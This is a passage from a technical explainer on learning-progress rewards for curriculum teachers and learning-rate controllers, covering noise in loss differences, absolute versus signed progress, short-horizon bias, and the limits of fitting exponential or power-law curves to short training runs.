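The pure-noise task scores almost twice as high as the learnable one. With α = 0.1, a single head from the fair coin moves the student's prediction from 0.5 to about 0.512, which lowers the loss on that same flip by 0.0247. A tail moves the prediction equally far the other way, so prediction gain is 0.0247 for both outcomes, even though the student's average loss on new flips rises very slightly. Self prediction gain is about +0.025 if the fresh flip matches the old one and −0.025 if it doesn't, so it is right on average, but each measurement is off by about 0.025.

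Larger batches shrink the bias, because averaging over B flips divides the variance by B. With 32 flips per batch, the fair coin scores 0.008α and the 90% coin 0.043α, so the teacher chooses correctly. The problem returns as the student improves and true progress slows. Once the student's prediction for the 90% coin passes about 0.83, the fair coin scores higher again, although the student still has something to learn about the other coin.

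### What Graves and colleagues found

Their students were LSTMs, an older type of network for processing sequences, and they ran each configuration ten times. The first experiment comes closest to testing the noise problem. They trained eleven n-gram models on the King James Bible, with n from 0 to 10. These are simple statistical models that predict each character from up to n preceding ones. Each model then generated a million characters of text for the student to learn from. The text is mostly noise at low n and gains structure as n rises, so the best strategy is known in advance to be training only on the 10-gram text.

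The teachers rewarded with loss differences favored low n at first but tended to move towards higher n, though slowly and without much certainty, so the bias did not keep them on the noisy texts. Most of the teachers rewarded for increases in the network's complexity, roughly the amount of information stored in its weights, moved to the 10-gram text much faster.

In the second experiment, the student had to read a sequence of random bit patterns and reproduce it several times. Sequence length and number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, making 169 tasks, and the hardest was the target. A student trained only on the target learned nothing. Choosing tasks by prediction gain, self prediction gain or target prediction gain was somewhat faster than choosing them uniformly at random, mostly in the early stages. Networks trained by a different method, variational inference, reached the target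 about twice as fast when tasks were chosen by one of the complexity measures as when they were chosen uniformly at random.

Gradient prediction gain, which skips the second loss measurement and uses ‖g(x)‖² instead, did much worse than uniform sampling. Graves and colleagues attribute this to bias from the approximation. But in the derivation above, prediction gain equals α‖g(x)‖², and the constant factor α disappears when the program rescales the rewards, so the two should have performed alike. The difference must come from something the derivation leaves out, such as the curvature of the loss or the optimiser, which was not plain gradient descent. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how prediction gain behaves in real networks.

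The third experiment used bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. Prediction gain was clearly faster than uniform sampling and clearly completed more tasks, where completing a task meant getting its error below 5%. Self prediction gain had the same advantages to a lesser degree, and the other measures did about as well as uniform sampling or worse.

The biased measure was the most consistent in ordinary training, probably in part because of its lower variance. The tasks may also have suited it, since in both the copying and the bAbI experiments the right answer follows from the input, and no task consists of pure noise. Uniform sampling was also a "surprisingly strong benchmark". Graves and colleagues suspect that the tasks on which the student is improving fastest produce the largest gradients, so those tasks dominate training even when the teacher samples them uniformly.

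### How much one difference can tell

Measuring loss on fresh data removes the bias but not the random error. Suppose a program averages over 10,000 fresh examples whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 2, so that each measured loss has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that the student's true loss falls by 0.001 per step.

The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028, which is 28 times the progress it is meant to measure. It has the right sign about 51% of the time. Picking the best of several tasks makes this worse. If a teacher measures this difference once on each of 20 tasks and none of them improves, the loss on the best-looking task will still appear to have dropped by about 0.053.

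A designer can do much better by fitting a straight line to many measurements and using its slope. For n equally spaced points with error σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Estimate of progress per step | Standard error | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| One difference | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Slope through 10 points | 0.0022 | 0.001 |
| First minus last of 100 points, divided by 99 | 0.00029 | 0.001 |
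| Slope through 100 points | 0.00007 | 0.001 |

Most of the gain comes from the longer gap between the first and last measurements, because real progress accumulates over that gap while the error stays the same. Ten points are still too few here.

Measuring both losses on the same examples, as self prediction gain does, also reduces the noise, because an example that is hard before a training step is usually hard after it. If the errors in the two losses have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference drops from 0.028 to 0.0028. This doesn't remove the real fluctuations in the student's loss from training on random batches.

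One drawback of smoothing is delay. If the student stops improving, the slope of a line fitted to the last 100 points is still 90% of its old value 20 steps later and half of it after 50 steps. A teacher that relies on this slope will keep assigning a task after the student has stopped learning from it.

The designer also has to assume a shape for the loss curve. A straight line fits poorly when the curve is flattening out, and its slope overstates the current rate of progress. Fitting the line over a shorter window reduces this error but makes the slope estimate noisier. Fitting a curved formula can also reduce the error, but it requires stronger assumptions about the shape.

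### Teachers that follow the slope

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) built several teachers of this kind in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. One of them, the Window algorithm, stores the last ten scores on each task and when it recorded them, fits a line, and uses the slope as the reward. It averages each new slope with earlier ones and usually picks the task with the steepest average.

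In one experiment, an LSTM learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The score was accuracy on 4,096 validation examples spread evenly over nine tasks, or about 455 per task. At 50% accuracy, each task's score has a standard error of 0.023, close to the 0.02 assumed above, and the slope through ten such scores has a standard error of about 0.0026 per step. That may be small enough here, because each of the teacher's steps covers 40,960 training examples and progress per step can be large.

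The teachers beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-designed curriculum on this task. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the manual curriculum was hard to beat. In a Minecraft maze, the Window algorithm matched a hand-designed curriculum, while a student trained only on the final maze made no progress. Each result comes from three runs, and the Minecraft figures exclude some unsuccessful runs.

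Matiisen and colleagues found it crucial to use the absolute value of the slope. While a student practises one task, it often gets worse at others, and a teacher using the signed slope would avoid exactly the tasks the student is forgetting. If the teacher uses the absolute value, it assigns as much practice to a task the student is quickly getting worse at as to one it is improving on equally fast.

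The same rule also rewards forgetting and relearning. Suppose accuracy on a task falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the student works on something else, then climbs back to 0.9 when the teacher returns to it. The signed changes add up to zero, but the absolute changes add up to 0.4, twice the total from counting only improvements. A policy trained to maximise total absolute progress would therefore have an incentive to let accuracy fall on purpose, although the teachers described here don't, because they don't plan ahead.

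Taking absolute values also makes noise look like progress, because errors that average zero still have a positive average absolute value. In the example above, a single difference on a task with no progress has an average absolute value of about 0.023, and averaging more of these absolute values doesn't reduce it. Averaging before taking the absolute value, as the Window algorithm does, lets positive and negative errors cancel.

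*Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) describes ALP-GMM, a teacher algorithm that creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker by choosing the height and spacing of stumps. Since ALP-GMM almost never picks the same course twice, it takes the absolute difference between the walker's score on each new course and its score on the most similar earlier one. It then groups the last 250 courses into clusters and samples mostly from those with a large average difference, but chooses one course in five at random.

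Despite the possible noise, ALP-GMM worked well. After 20 million steps, walkers trained on the courses it chose had mastered 39.6% of the test courses, against 18.2% for walkers trained on random courses, averaged over 32 runs. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which made many more courses impossible, the figures were 34.3% and 12.6%. A walker that fails every impossible course in much the same way produces small differences on those courses, which may be why ALP-GMM did not favor them. For a four-legged walker that could handle most courses easily, random selection worked just as well.

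*Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) compares signed and absolute progress more directly. In it, a teacher called LP-ACRL chooses training tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. LP-ACRL measures the change in the robot's average reward on each task between two stages of training and samples tasks with probability proportional to e^(change/β), where β controls how strongly sampling favors the tasks with the largest increases. One of the baselines uses the same formula with the absolute value of the change.

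Signed progress did better than absolute progress on flat ground with eight ranges of target speed. The absolute version at first neglected the easy tasks because rewards on the hard ones fluctuated so much, and later gave too much weight to oscillations in the easy tasks. The signed version did not need the absolute value to protect old skills, because when progress on the fastest speeds stalled, it moved back to slower ones where the robot was still improving. On a larger set of 600 combinations of speed, turning rate and terrain, LP-ACRL reached 80% success within 1,500 training iterations, a level most baselines did not reach in 3,000.

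This does not refute the earlier result, because the students, tasks and ways of estimating progress all differ. Absolute progress is useful when declines reflect real forgetting but misleads the teacher when they are mostly fluctuation.

### No progress yet, or none left

Even a precisely measured slope can't distinguish a task the student will never learn from one it is not ready for, because both show zero progress. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) reports this problem in a slope-based teacher with three tasks: unlocking a door, unlocking it to pick up a box, and doing the same with the door blocked. At the start the student scored zero on all three, so the teacher couldn't tell them apart and spent 66% of the training on the two harder tasks. Around step 500,000 the student had learned the first two, but the teacher still spent 90% of the training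 on them, because it divides training in proportion to absolute slopes and a small remaining slope on a learned task outweighs a zero slope on an unlearned one.

Their alternative estimates how well the student has mastered each task from where its recent average score falls between the lowest and highest known averages. It favors unmastered tasks whose prerequisites the student has mastered. With the slope-based teacher, the median score on the three hardest tasks in a series of six that involve finding a key was still near zero after 10 million steps. With the new teacher, at least three-quarters of the runs scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps.

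The comparison is somewhat uneven. The new teacher needs the designer to specify which tasks come before which, and it still uses the absolute slope as part of its score. Willems and colleagues also tuned its settings but took the slope-based teacher's settings from the earlier paper. However, the two failures they describe don't depend on the comparison.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) finds the same weakness at a larger scale. Measurements of past progress are noisy, and they may be out of date because they describe an earlier version of the student. According to the paper, picking the task with the highest expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, training on one does not immediately affect the others, and it does not change how much the student can learn later. Shared networks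 usually violate the second condition, and a curriculum is useful largely because practice on one task helps with another.

In their experiments, a student learned 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. Choosing goals by absolute progress worked better than sampling them uniformly when performance was averaged over all the goals, but it mostly failed when only one difficult goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, its success rates were 2% for reaching a dungeon, 0% for collecting 64 pieces of wood and 0% for placing a furnace. The teacher had no progress on the target to measure, and it couldn't value progress on other goals that might lead to it. When a language model estimated which goals help with others and when each goal was ready to practise, the rates rose to 44%, 17% and 79%.

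### Recent signals for language models

When language models learn from graded answers, the teacher often uses success rates instead of losses, and these are similarly noisy. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks how the difficulty of individual problems changes during such training. It estimates each success rate from 32 sampled answers and ignores changes below 0.125. For a problem with a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation that is also 0.125. Roughly a third of these problems would therefore reach the threshold between two checkpoints even if the model had not changed.

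One way to avoid noisy differences is to stop measuring progress. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewards the teacher with the average absolute advantage. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the answers to the same problem, divided by their standard deviation. For answers marked right or wrong, with success rate p, the average absolute value is

2·√(p(1 − p))

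*Actor-Curator* (2026) derives the same formula, which has its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5, so the teacher favors problems the student solves half the time. It does so because larger advantages produce larger updates to the student's parameters, but a large update is not necessarily an improvement, as the fair coin shows. A yes-or-no question that the student can only guess at has a 50% success rate, so it would earn the maximum reward for as long as the student kept guessing. Portelas and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, noting that teachers that look for intermediate difficulty can get stuck on goals where the student's performance stays middling.

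## Why can the fastest early drop in loss give a worse final model?

Rewarding quick progress can favor the wrong policy even if every loss is measured exactly. A student's loss often drops as soon as its learning rate goes down, and a policy that controls the rate can trigger this drop at almost any time. If it does so early, the student learns slowly for the rest of the run and ends up worse than it could have been.

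*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) calls this short-horizon bias. The paper studies algorithms that tune a learning rate by looking a limited number of steps ahead. These algorithms don't use reinforcement learning, but a policy with a short-term reward faces the same choice.

### Steep and shallow directions

The loss changes quickly when the student's parameters move in some directions and slowly when they move in others. In the steep directions, differences between batches push the parameters back and forth across their best values, and a higher learning rate makes these swings larger. Cutting the rate shrinks the swings, so the loss falls at once. But the same cut slows progress in the shallow directions, where the gradient is small and the parameters need a high rate to move far.

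*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss landscape to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the student moves quickly downstream but also bounces between the hillsides, which raises its loss. The bouncing hides that progress in the loss until the learning rate is cut near the end and the student settles by the river.

Wu and colleagues analyse the effect in a simplified model, the noisy quadratic. Each direction has a curvature h, which measures its steepness, and the parameter has a distance θ from its best value. Each batch shifts the apparent best value by a random amount c, with mean 0 and variance σ². A gradient step with learning rate α then gives

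θ′ = (1 − αh)·θ + αh·c

Let A be the average of θ², the mean squared error in that direction. Since c is independent of θ and averages zero, the cross term vanishes:

A′ = (1 − αh)²·A + α²h²σ²

The first term is the remaining old error, and the second is new error from the noise. The excess loss (the loss above the lowest achievable value) is ½·Σ h·A over all directions.

A greedy schedule picks the rate that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step. For gradient descent without momentum (which would carry part of each step over into the next), this rate is

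α = Σ h²A / Σ h³(A + σ²)

A policy rewarded with loss differences would follow this schedule if γ were 0, because only the next drop would count.

### A worked example with two directions

The numbers below are made up, and the results come from the recurrence for A, not from the paper. The steep direction has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and mean squared error 1. The shallow direction has curvature 0.01, no noise and mean squared error 400. The excess loss starts at ½ × (1 × 1 + 0.01 × 400) = 2.5.

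One step at a rate of 0.1 gives

- steep: 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.82
- shallow: 0.999² × 400 = 399.2
- excess loss: ½ × (0.82 + 3.992) = 2.41

One step at a rate of 1 gives

- steep: 0² × 1 + 1² × 1 = 1
- shallow: 0.99² × 400 = 392.04
- excess loss: ½ × (1 + 3.920) = 2.46

Repeating these steps gives the following values.

| Step | Excess loss at rate 0.1 | Excess loss at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
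| 1 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| 110, with the last ten steps at 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.35 |

The low-rate run is ahead for the first 14 steps but far behind by step 100, when nearly all of its remaining loss is in the shallow direction, where progress is slow. In the high-rate run, 0.50 of the remaining 0.77 loss comes from swings in the steep direction, and ten steps at the lower rate remove most of that 0.50.

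The greedy schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.52 and falls to 0.13 by the tenth step. After 100 steps its excess loss is about 1.7, no better than with a constant rate of 0.1, even though each rate was the best possible one for the next step.

### Why the bias needs noise and uneven curvature

With a single direction, a smaller error now always allows a smaller error later, so the greedy schedule also gives the best final loss. Wu and colleagues prove this for gradient descent without momentum. If A and σ² both start at 1, the greedy schedule reduces A to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The greedy schedule is also best with many directions if they all have the same curvature, noise and starting error.

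When the loss is steeper in some directions than in others, its total doesn't show which direction the error is in. In the example, error in the steep direction disappears within a few steps whenever the learning rate falls, while error in the shallow direction takes hundreds of steps to halve at a learning rate of 0.1. Two students with the same loss now can therefore have very different losses after further training.

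Without noise, the conflict in the example disappears. A learning rate of 1 removes all the error in the steep direction in the first step and lowers the excess loss to 1.96, compared with 2.40 for a rate of 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature.

That conclusion assumes that the greedy schedule chooses the momentum as well as the learning rate. A controller that sets only the learning rate can be short-sighted even with exact gradients. In the noise-free example, a step at rate 1 removes the steep part of the error, and a second step at rate 100 removes the shallow part, leaving no error. The greedy schedule uses rates of 1.04 and then 20.8, which leave an excess loss of 1.54.

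### What happened in experiments

Wu and colleagues first compared schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached a final loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed learning rate and momentum and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell during that time.

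They then trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the schedule

α_t = α_0 / (1 + t/5000)^β

and tuned α_0 and β for the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The values of β for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than 100, with the shorter horizon favoring much faster decay. When they trained networks for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the one tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one tuned for the full run. The differences in classification error were smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

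The size of this gap may be partly due to the learning-rate formula. Cutting the rate tenfold within 100 steps requires a β of about 116, which would divide the rate by 5^116 by step 20,000. Tuning the schedule on the first 100 steps gives little information about what the rate should be afterward, so some of the damage could come from extending the schedule that far.

A second experiment avoided this problem by adjusting the learning rate and momentum during training. Every ten steps, the algorithm thoroughly tuned both settings to minimize the loss five steps later. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the learning rate soon became very small whatever its starting value, and the networks did much worse than ones trained with a hand-tuned fixed rate. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise by using a single batch for all five steps, the learning rate instead grew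 so large that training became unstable.

Other researchers have found the same bias. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), Adam's learning rate started close to its best value, but tuning it over very short stretches of training lowered it and worsened the results. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020), Micaelli and Storkey found that one-step tuning always produced learning rates that were too small.

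The effect is stronger on some datasets than on others. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short and full horizons in runs of 200 to 1,000 steps. The full horizon was substantially better on small datasets of numerical measurements but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The paper suggests that on harder problems, tuning may get stuck in similar places whatever the horizon.

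Short-horizon bias may also depend on which settings are tuned. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have mainly seen the bias with settings such as the learning rate, which affect how fast the student approaches a solution. Settings such as data augmentation change which solution it approaches, and several studies that tuned such settings over short horizons found no significant bias. The evidence for the bias is therefore stronger for learning-rate controllers than for teachers that choose data.

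### How the reward encourages an early cut

Undiscounted loss differences over a full run reward only the final loss, so the bias enters through discounting or through episodes that stop early.

Suppose the policy in the two-direction example can cut the rate once, from 1 to 0.1, during a run of 100 steps. The cut lowers the loss along the steep direction, which adds about 0.47 to the total reward. The policy can get nearly all of this reward by cutting at any time up to the last dozen or so steps, but with discounting, the reward counts more the earlier it comes. The table shows the timing of the cut that maximises the discounted sum of loss drops, again calculated from the recurrence.

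| Discount factor γ | Steps at rate 1 before the cut | Excess loss at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 87 | 0.40 |

Ending episodes early has a similar effect even without discounting. If each episode lasts ten steps, a constant rate of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.46 and a constant rate of 1 gives 0.36, so training favors the low rate. A policy trained on such episodes may still choose the low rate in a full run.

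This process requires no intent to cheat. The loss really falls, the program measures it correctly, and reinforcement learning makes the action that came before the fall more likely. The policy needs no information about how the program computes the reward, or even about whether the run will continue. A designer who looked only at the reward could easily mistake the early cut for good control.

### Rewarding only the end

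The most direct remedy is to base the reward on the final loss, as Almeida and colleagues do, or on undiscounted loss differences over complete runs. Both options require more computation and make the credit for each action noisier. They can also produce risky schedules. Wu and colleagues had to cap the learning rate in their quadratic experiment because the optimised schedule otherwise let the loss grow enormously before reducing it, which would be unstable in a real network.

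Training on final loss can take a lot of computation. VeLO is a neural network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating a student's parameters. Training it on the final loss of runs of up to 200,000 steps took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO still did not work reliably on models with more than 600 million parameters.

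If every part of the training process is differentiable, a designer can replace the reward with an exact gradient of the final result. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes this gradient by working backwards through the run. It saves memory by storing only some of the student's earlier states and recomputing the rest. For a run of T steps split repeatedly into k segments, each gradient takes roughly 1 + log_k(T) times the computation of one run and storage for about k·log_k(T) states. With T = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about five times the computation of one run and storage for about 40 states.

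Ordinary training often produced infinite or useless gradients, so Engstrom and colleagues had to change the student's design, for example by widening the network and scaling down its output. Some of these changes slightly reduced accuracy. The method then found a CIFAR-10 learning-rate schedule that matched the best one from a grid search. It can't directly handle an agent that rewrites training code, since there is no gradient with respect to an arbitrary edit.

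### Making fewer, longer decisions

With a discount factor γ, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1−γ) decisions. At γ = 0.99, that is about 100 training steps if the policy acts at every step, but 5,000 if each action lasts for 50 steps. Longer actions also make learning easier, according to *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), a study from a different field, because fewer decisions compete for credit over the same stretch of time.

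If each decision covers more steps, the policy can change the rate less often, and the bias remains if the policy still considers only the next reward. In the two-direction example, a policy that compares rates of 0.1 and 1 over 20 steps correctly chooses 1 at first. Over the next 20 steps, though, a rate of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.52 and a rate of 1 lowers it by only 0.44. The policy therefore cuts the rate to 0.1 at step 20 and ends with a loss of 1.17 after 100 steps, when it could have reached 0.40.

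Micaelli and Storkey combined longer decisions with the final loss as the target. Using gradients rather than a policy, they kept one learning rate for W consecutive steps. If the errors in the gradients for different steps are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the shared gradient is at most

MSE_1/W + ε²(W² − 1)/12

where MSE_1 is the error without sharing and ε is the largest change in the ideal gradient from one step to the next. Sharing therefore reduces noise but introduces a bias that grows with W. On a dataset of house numbers, tuning a separate rate for each step produced rates that were far too high, while sharing each rate over about 50 steps gave a schedule that beat a standard one. On CIFAR-10, with about 10,000 steps per run, the method reached test accuracy about 10 percentage points higher than one-step tuning.

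Another option is to lower the rate briefly before each measurement, record the loss, and then restore the student to its earlier state. In the example, one step at a rate of 1 followed by ten at 0.1 brings the excess loss to 2.005, while 11 steps at 0.1 bring it to 2.029. With this cooldown, the better long-term choice has the lower measured loss from the first step. However, each measurement takes ten extra training steps, and the right cooldown length depends on the student.

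### Improving the conditioning

Wu and colleagues suggest removing the cause of the conflict, either with a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient so that steep and shallow directions behave more alike, or with larger batches, which reduce the noise. If a preconditioner made the shallow steps in the example 100 times larger, one step at a rate of 1 would reduce the excess loss to 0.5, compared with 2.03 at a rate of 0.1, and the short-sighted choice would be the right one. Both methods take more computation per step, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether any practical method goes far enough. Adam already rescales each parameter's steps, but tuning over very short horizons still lowered its learning rate.

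### Recent systems

Some newer systems avoid the problem by leaving the learning-rate schedule to people. The Celo2 optimiser learns only the direction of each update and the relative sizes of its parts, while the user sets the overall step size and its decay. Moudgil and colleagues trained it in 4.5 GPU-hours on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, to minimise the average loss over each run. Celo2 beat a tuned version of Adam on an image-recognition run of 50,000 steps, but the user has to search for a learning rate for each new task.

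*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) aims to extend the horizon. Learned optimisers usually start each practice run from scratch, so they see early training far more often than late training. The paper's method saves the student model at its lowest loss and starts 80% of later runs from a saved student. This change alone made training unstable, because the optimiser faced late, difficult stages before it had learned reliable updates. The method therefore also makes the optimiser imitate a standard one at first, then gradually relaxes this constraint. With both changes, the learned optimiser Celo2 beat the strong hand-designed optimisers AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it improved on the original Celo2 but lost to Muon.

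*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding a policy with loss differences. Its policy adjusts learning rates while a language model trains. The reward combines the drop in log loss at each step with a longer-term trend and a term for gradient stability. The discount factor is 0.99 per training step, so rewards matter over about 100 steps, while runs last 11,000 to 100,000 steps. The policy can only multiply the rates of a standard schedule by a factor between about 0.27 and 3.7, and each adjustment starts from that schedule rather than from the previous adjustment.

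With these limits, the policy reached a perplexity of 22.86 on a model with 130 million parameters, against 24.50 for a tuned standard schedule. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Shang and colleagues also tested two simpler policies that set one rate for the whole model. The one tied to the standard schedule reached 23.74, while the one whose adjustments built on each other reached 27.09.

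These results show the value of limiting a learned controller, but they are not evidence of short-horizon bias, which would have pushed the learning rate down. The successful policy kept its average rate above the standard schedule. In a separate test with a larger adjustment range, the unanchored policy's rate drifted up to an average of 5.7 times the standard schedule, and the run ended at a perplexity of 79.58. The loss never spiked during that run, so a safeguard that checks for sudden jumps did not detect the failure.

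## What do exponential decay and power-law fits assume about a loss curve?

To avoid short-horizon bias, a fitted-curve reward uses the predicted final loss rather than the early drop. But a short run rarely reveals the shape of the rest of the curve, so the prediction depends heavily on the formula. The most common formulas, exponential decay and a power law, can predict very different final losses from the same few measurements.

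### The two formulas

Exponential decay has the form

L(t) = F + A·exp(−t/τ)

and a power law has the form

L(t) = F + B·t^(−c)

Here t is the number of training steps and F is the floor. In exponential decay, A is the distance to the floor at step 0, and the time constant τ is the number of steps it takes for that distance to shrink to 1/e (about 37%) of its value. In the power law, B is the distance at step 1, and a larger exponent c makes it shrink faster. With c = 0.5, the distance halves each time the number of steps quadruples.

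The formulas differ most late in a run. With τ = 1,000, exponential decay leaves less than a 20,000th of the initial distance after 10,000 steps, so further training is nearly useless. At that point, a power law with c = 0.5 still has a tenth of the distance it had at step 100. Continuing to step 1,000,000 would remove nine-tenths of what is left.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that calling a curve exponential or a power law is meaningful only if the horizontal axis is clear. A power law in t is exponential decay in ln t, since t^(−c) = exp(−c·ln t).

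### Why the floor is hard to find

A least-squares fit picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the measured losses and the formula:

Σ (L_i − L(t_i))²

For any given τ, ordinary linear regression gives the best F and A, so a program only has to search over τ. The same method works for the power law, with c in place of τ.

On a short run, many combinations of floor and rate fit almost equally well. When t is much smaller than τ, exponential decay is approximately

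L(t) ≈ (F + A) − (A/τ)·t + (A/2τ²)·t²

The data quickly determine the starting height F + A and the slope A/τ. Only the last term, the slight bend in the curve, distinguishes a low floor with slow progress from a high floor with fast progress. For example, a curve with F = 2, A = 1 and τ = 1,000 and one with F = 1, A = 2 and τ = 2,000 both start at 3 and fall by about 0.001 per step. After 100 steps they differ by only 0.0024, although their floors differ by 1. A designer could not tell them apart with the measurement error of 0.02 assumed earlier for a single loss.

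Three equally spaced losses determine an exponential exactly. The distances to the floor shrink by the same factor each time, so (L_2 − F)² = (L_1 − F)(L_3 − F). Solving for F gives

F = (L_1·L_3 − L_2²) / (L_1 + L_3 − 2·L_2)

The denominator is the first drop minus the second. This difference is usually small, so small errors in the losses can change the estimated floor a lot.

### Where the two shapes come from

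Exponential decay is what gradient descent produces in a single direction of the quadratic model from the last section when there is no noise. Each step at learning rate α multiplies the distance θ by 1 − αh, where h is the curvature, so the excess loss after t steps is

½·h·θ_0²·(1 − αh)^(2t) ≈ ½·h·θ_0²·exp(−2αh·t)

when αh is small, so the time constant is τ = 1/(2αh). At a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 has a time constant of about 5 steps, and one with curvature 0.01 has a time constant of 500.

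A student has many directions, and their excess losses add up. Suppose each direction starts with half the excess loss of the one before and has four times its time constant:

D(t) = exp(−t) + ½·exp(−t/4) + ¼·exp(−t/16) + …

Putting 4t in place of t turns each term after the first into half of the term before it, so

D(4t) = exp(−4t) + ½·D(t)

The first term soon vanishes. After that, quadrupling the number of steps halves the distance to the floor, which is a power law with c = 0.5, apart from a slight ripple. Every direction decays exponentially, but as the faster ones finish, slower ones make up most of the remaining distance. If the sum has only ten terms, the power law ends once only the slowest direction, with a time constant of 262,144 steps, is left, and the rest of the curve is exponential.

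The same thing happens with a continuous spread of rates. Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, present a method that searches for good training settings by pausing and resuming runs. They assume that training loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value, but they average over all decay rates λ, weighted by a gamma distribution with parameters a and β. Their calculation rests on an integral that turns the exponentials into a power law:

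∫ exp(−λt)·(β^a/Γ(a))·λ^(a−1)·exp(−βλ) dλ = (β/(t + β))^a

For neural networks simplified to behave linearly, *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives a power-law loss from power laws in the curvatures and in the starting error along each direction. *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022) proves a converse, that if the loss under a constant learning rate follows a power law, the starting error in the shallowest directions must follow one too. With finitely many directions, the loss eventually stops following the power law and decays like the slowest exponential, and *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) gives a correction for that transition.

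The distribution of the training data can also explain the shape of a loss curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* models a learner that masters each situation after seeing one example of it. If K situations are equally common, the unmastered share after D examples is about exp(−D/K). If their frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of rare situations, the unmastered share follows a power law too. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models, where the smooth overall loss comes mainly from how many tokens the model learns at each stage, rather than from the shape of individual tokens' loss curves.

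### How a wrong shape reverses a ranking

The following runs are made up, and all the fits are calculated. In the first, the true loss is 2 + 2/√t, a power law with a floor of 2. Its losses at steps 100, 200 and 300 are 2.200000, 2.141421 and 2.115470. The three-point formula gives an exponential with a time constant of 123 steps and a floor of

F = (2.200000 × 2.115470 − 2.141421²) / (2.200000 + 2.115470 − 2 × 2.141421) ≈ 2.095

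The real run passes this "floor" near step 445 and reaches 2.02 at step 10,000.

In the second run, the true loss is 2.08 + 0.25·exp(−t/150), which levels off at 2.08. The table shows both runs' measured losses and the predictions from an exponential and a power law fitted through the same three points.

| | Power-law run | Exponential run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 100 | 2.200 | 2.208 |
| Loss at step 200 | 2.141 | 2.146 |
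| Loss at step 300 | 2.115 | 2.114 |
| Exponential prediction for step 10,000 | 2.095 | 2.080 |
| Power-law prediction for step 10,000 | 2.020 | 1.934 |
| True loss at step 10,000 | 2.020 | 2.080 |

At step 10,000 the power-law run's loss is 0.060 lower than the exponential run's, and from step 625 on it is lower than the exponential run's loss will ever be. The exponential fit wrongly puts the exponential run ahead by 0.015.

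The power law makes the opposite error on the exponential run. The fitted curve has an exponent of 0.236 and a floor of 1.795, and it predicts that the loss will fall by another 0.18 between steps 300 and 10,000, but the loss actually falls by 0.034. Assuming that the loss would stay at its last measured value would have been much more accurate.

If the designer fits the same formula to both runs, the errors don't cancel, and either formula wrongly ranks the exponential run first. To rank the runs correctly, the designer would have to fit each one with the formula that matches it, but three points aren't enough to identify that formula.

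More measurements over the same stretch don't help much, because the fitted exponential stays within 0.002 of the true power law between steps 100 and 300, and noise can easily hide a difference that small. Noise also shifts the fitted floor. If the middle loss of the power-law run were measured 0.01 too low, the exponential floor would be 2.111, and if it were measured 0.01 too high, the floor would be 2.013.

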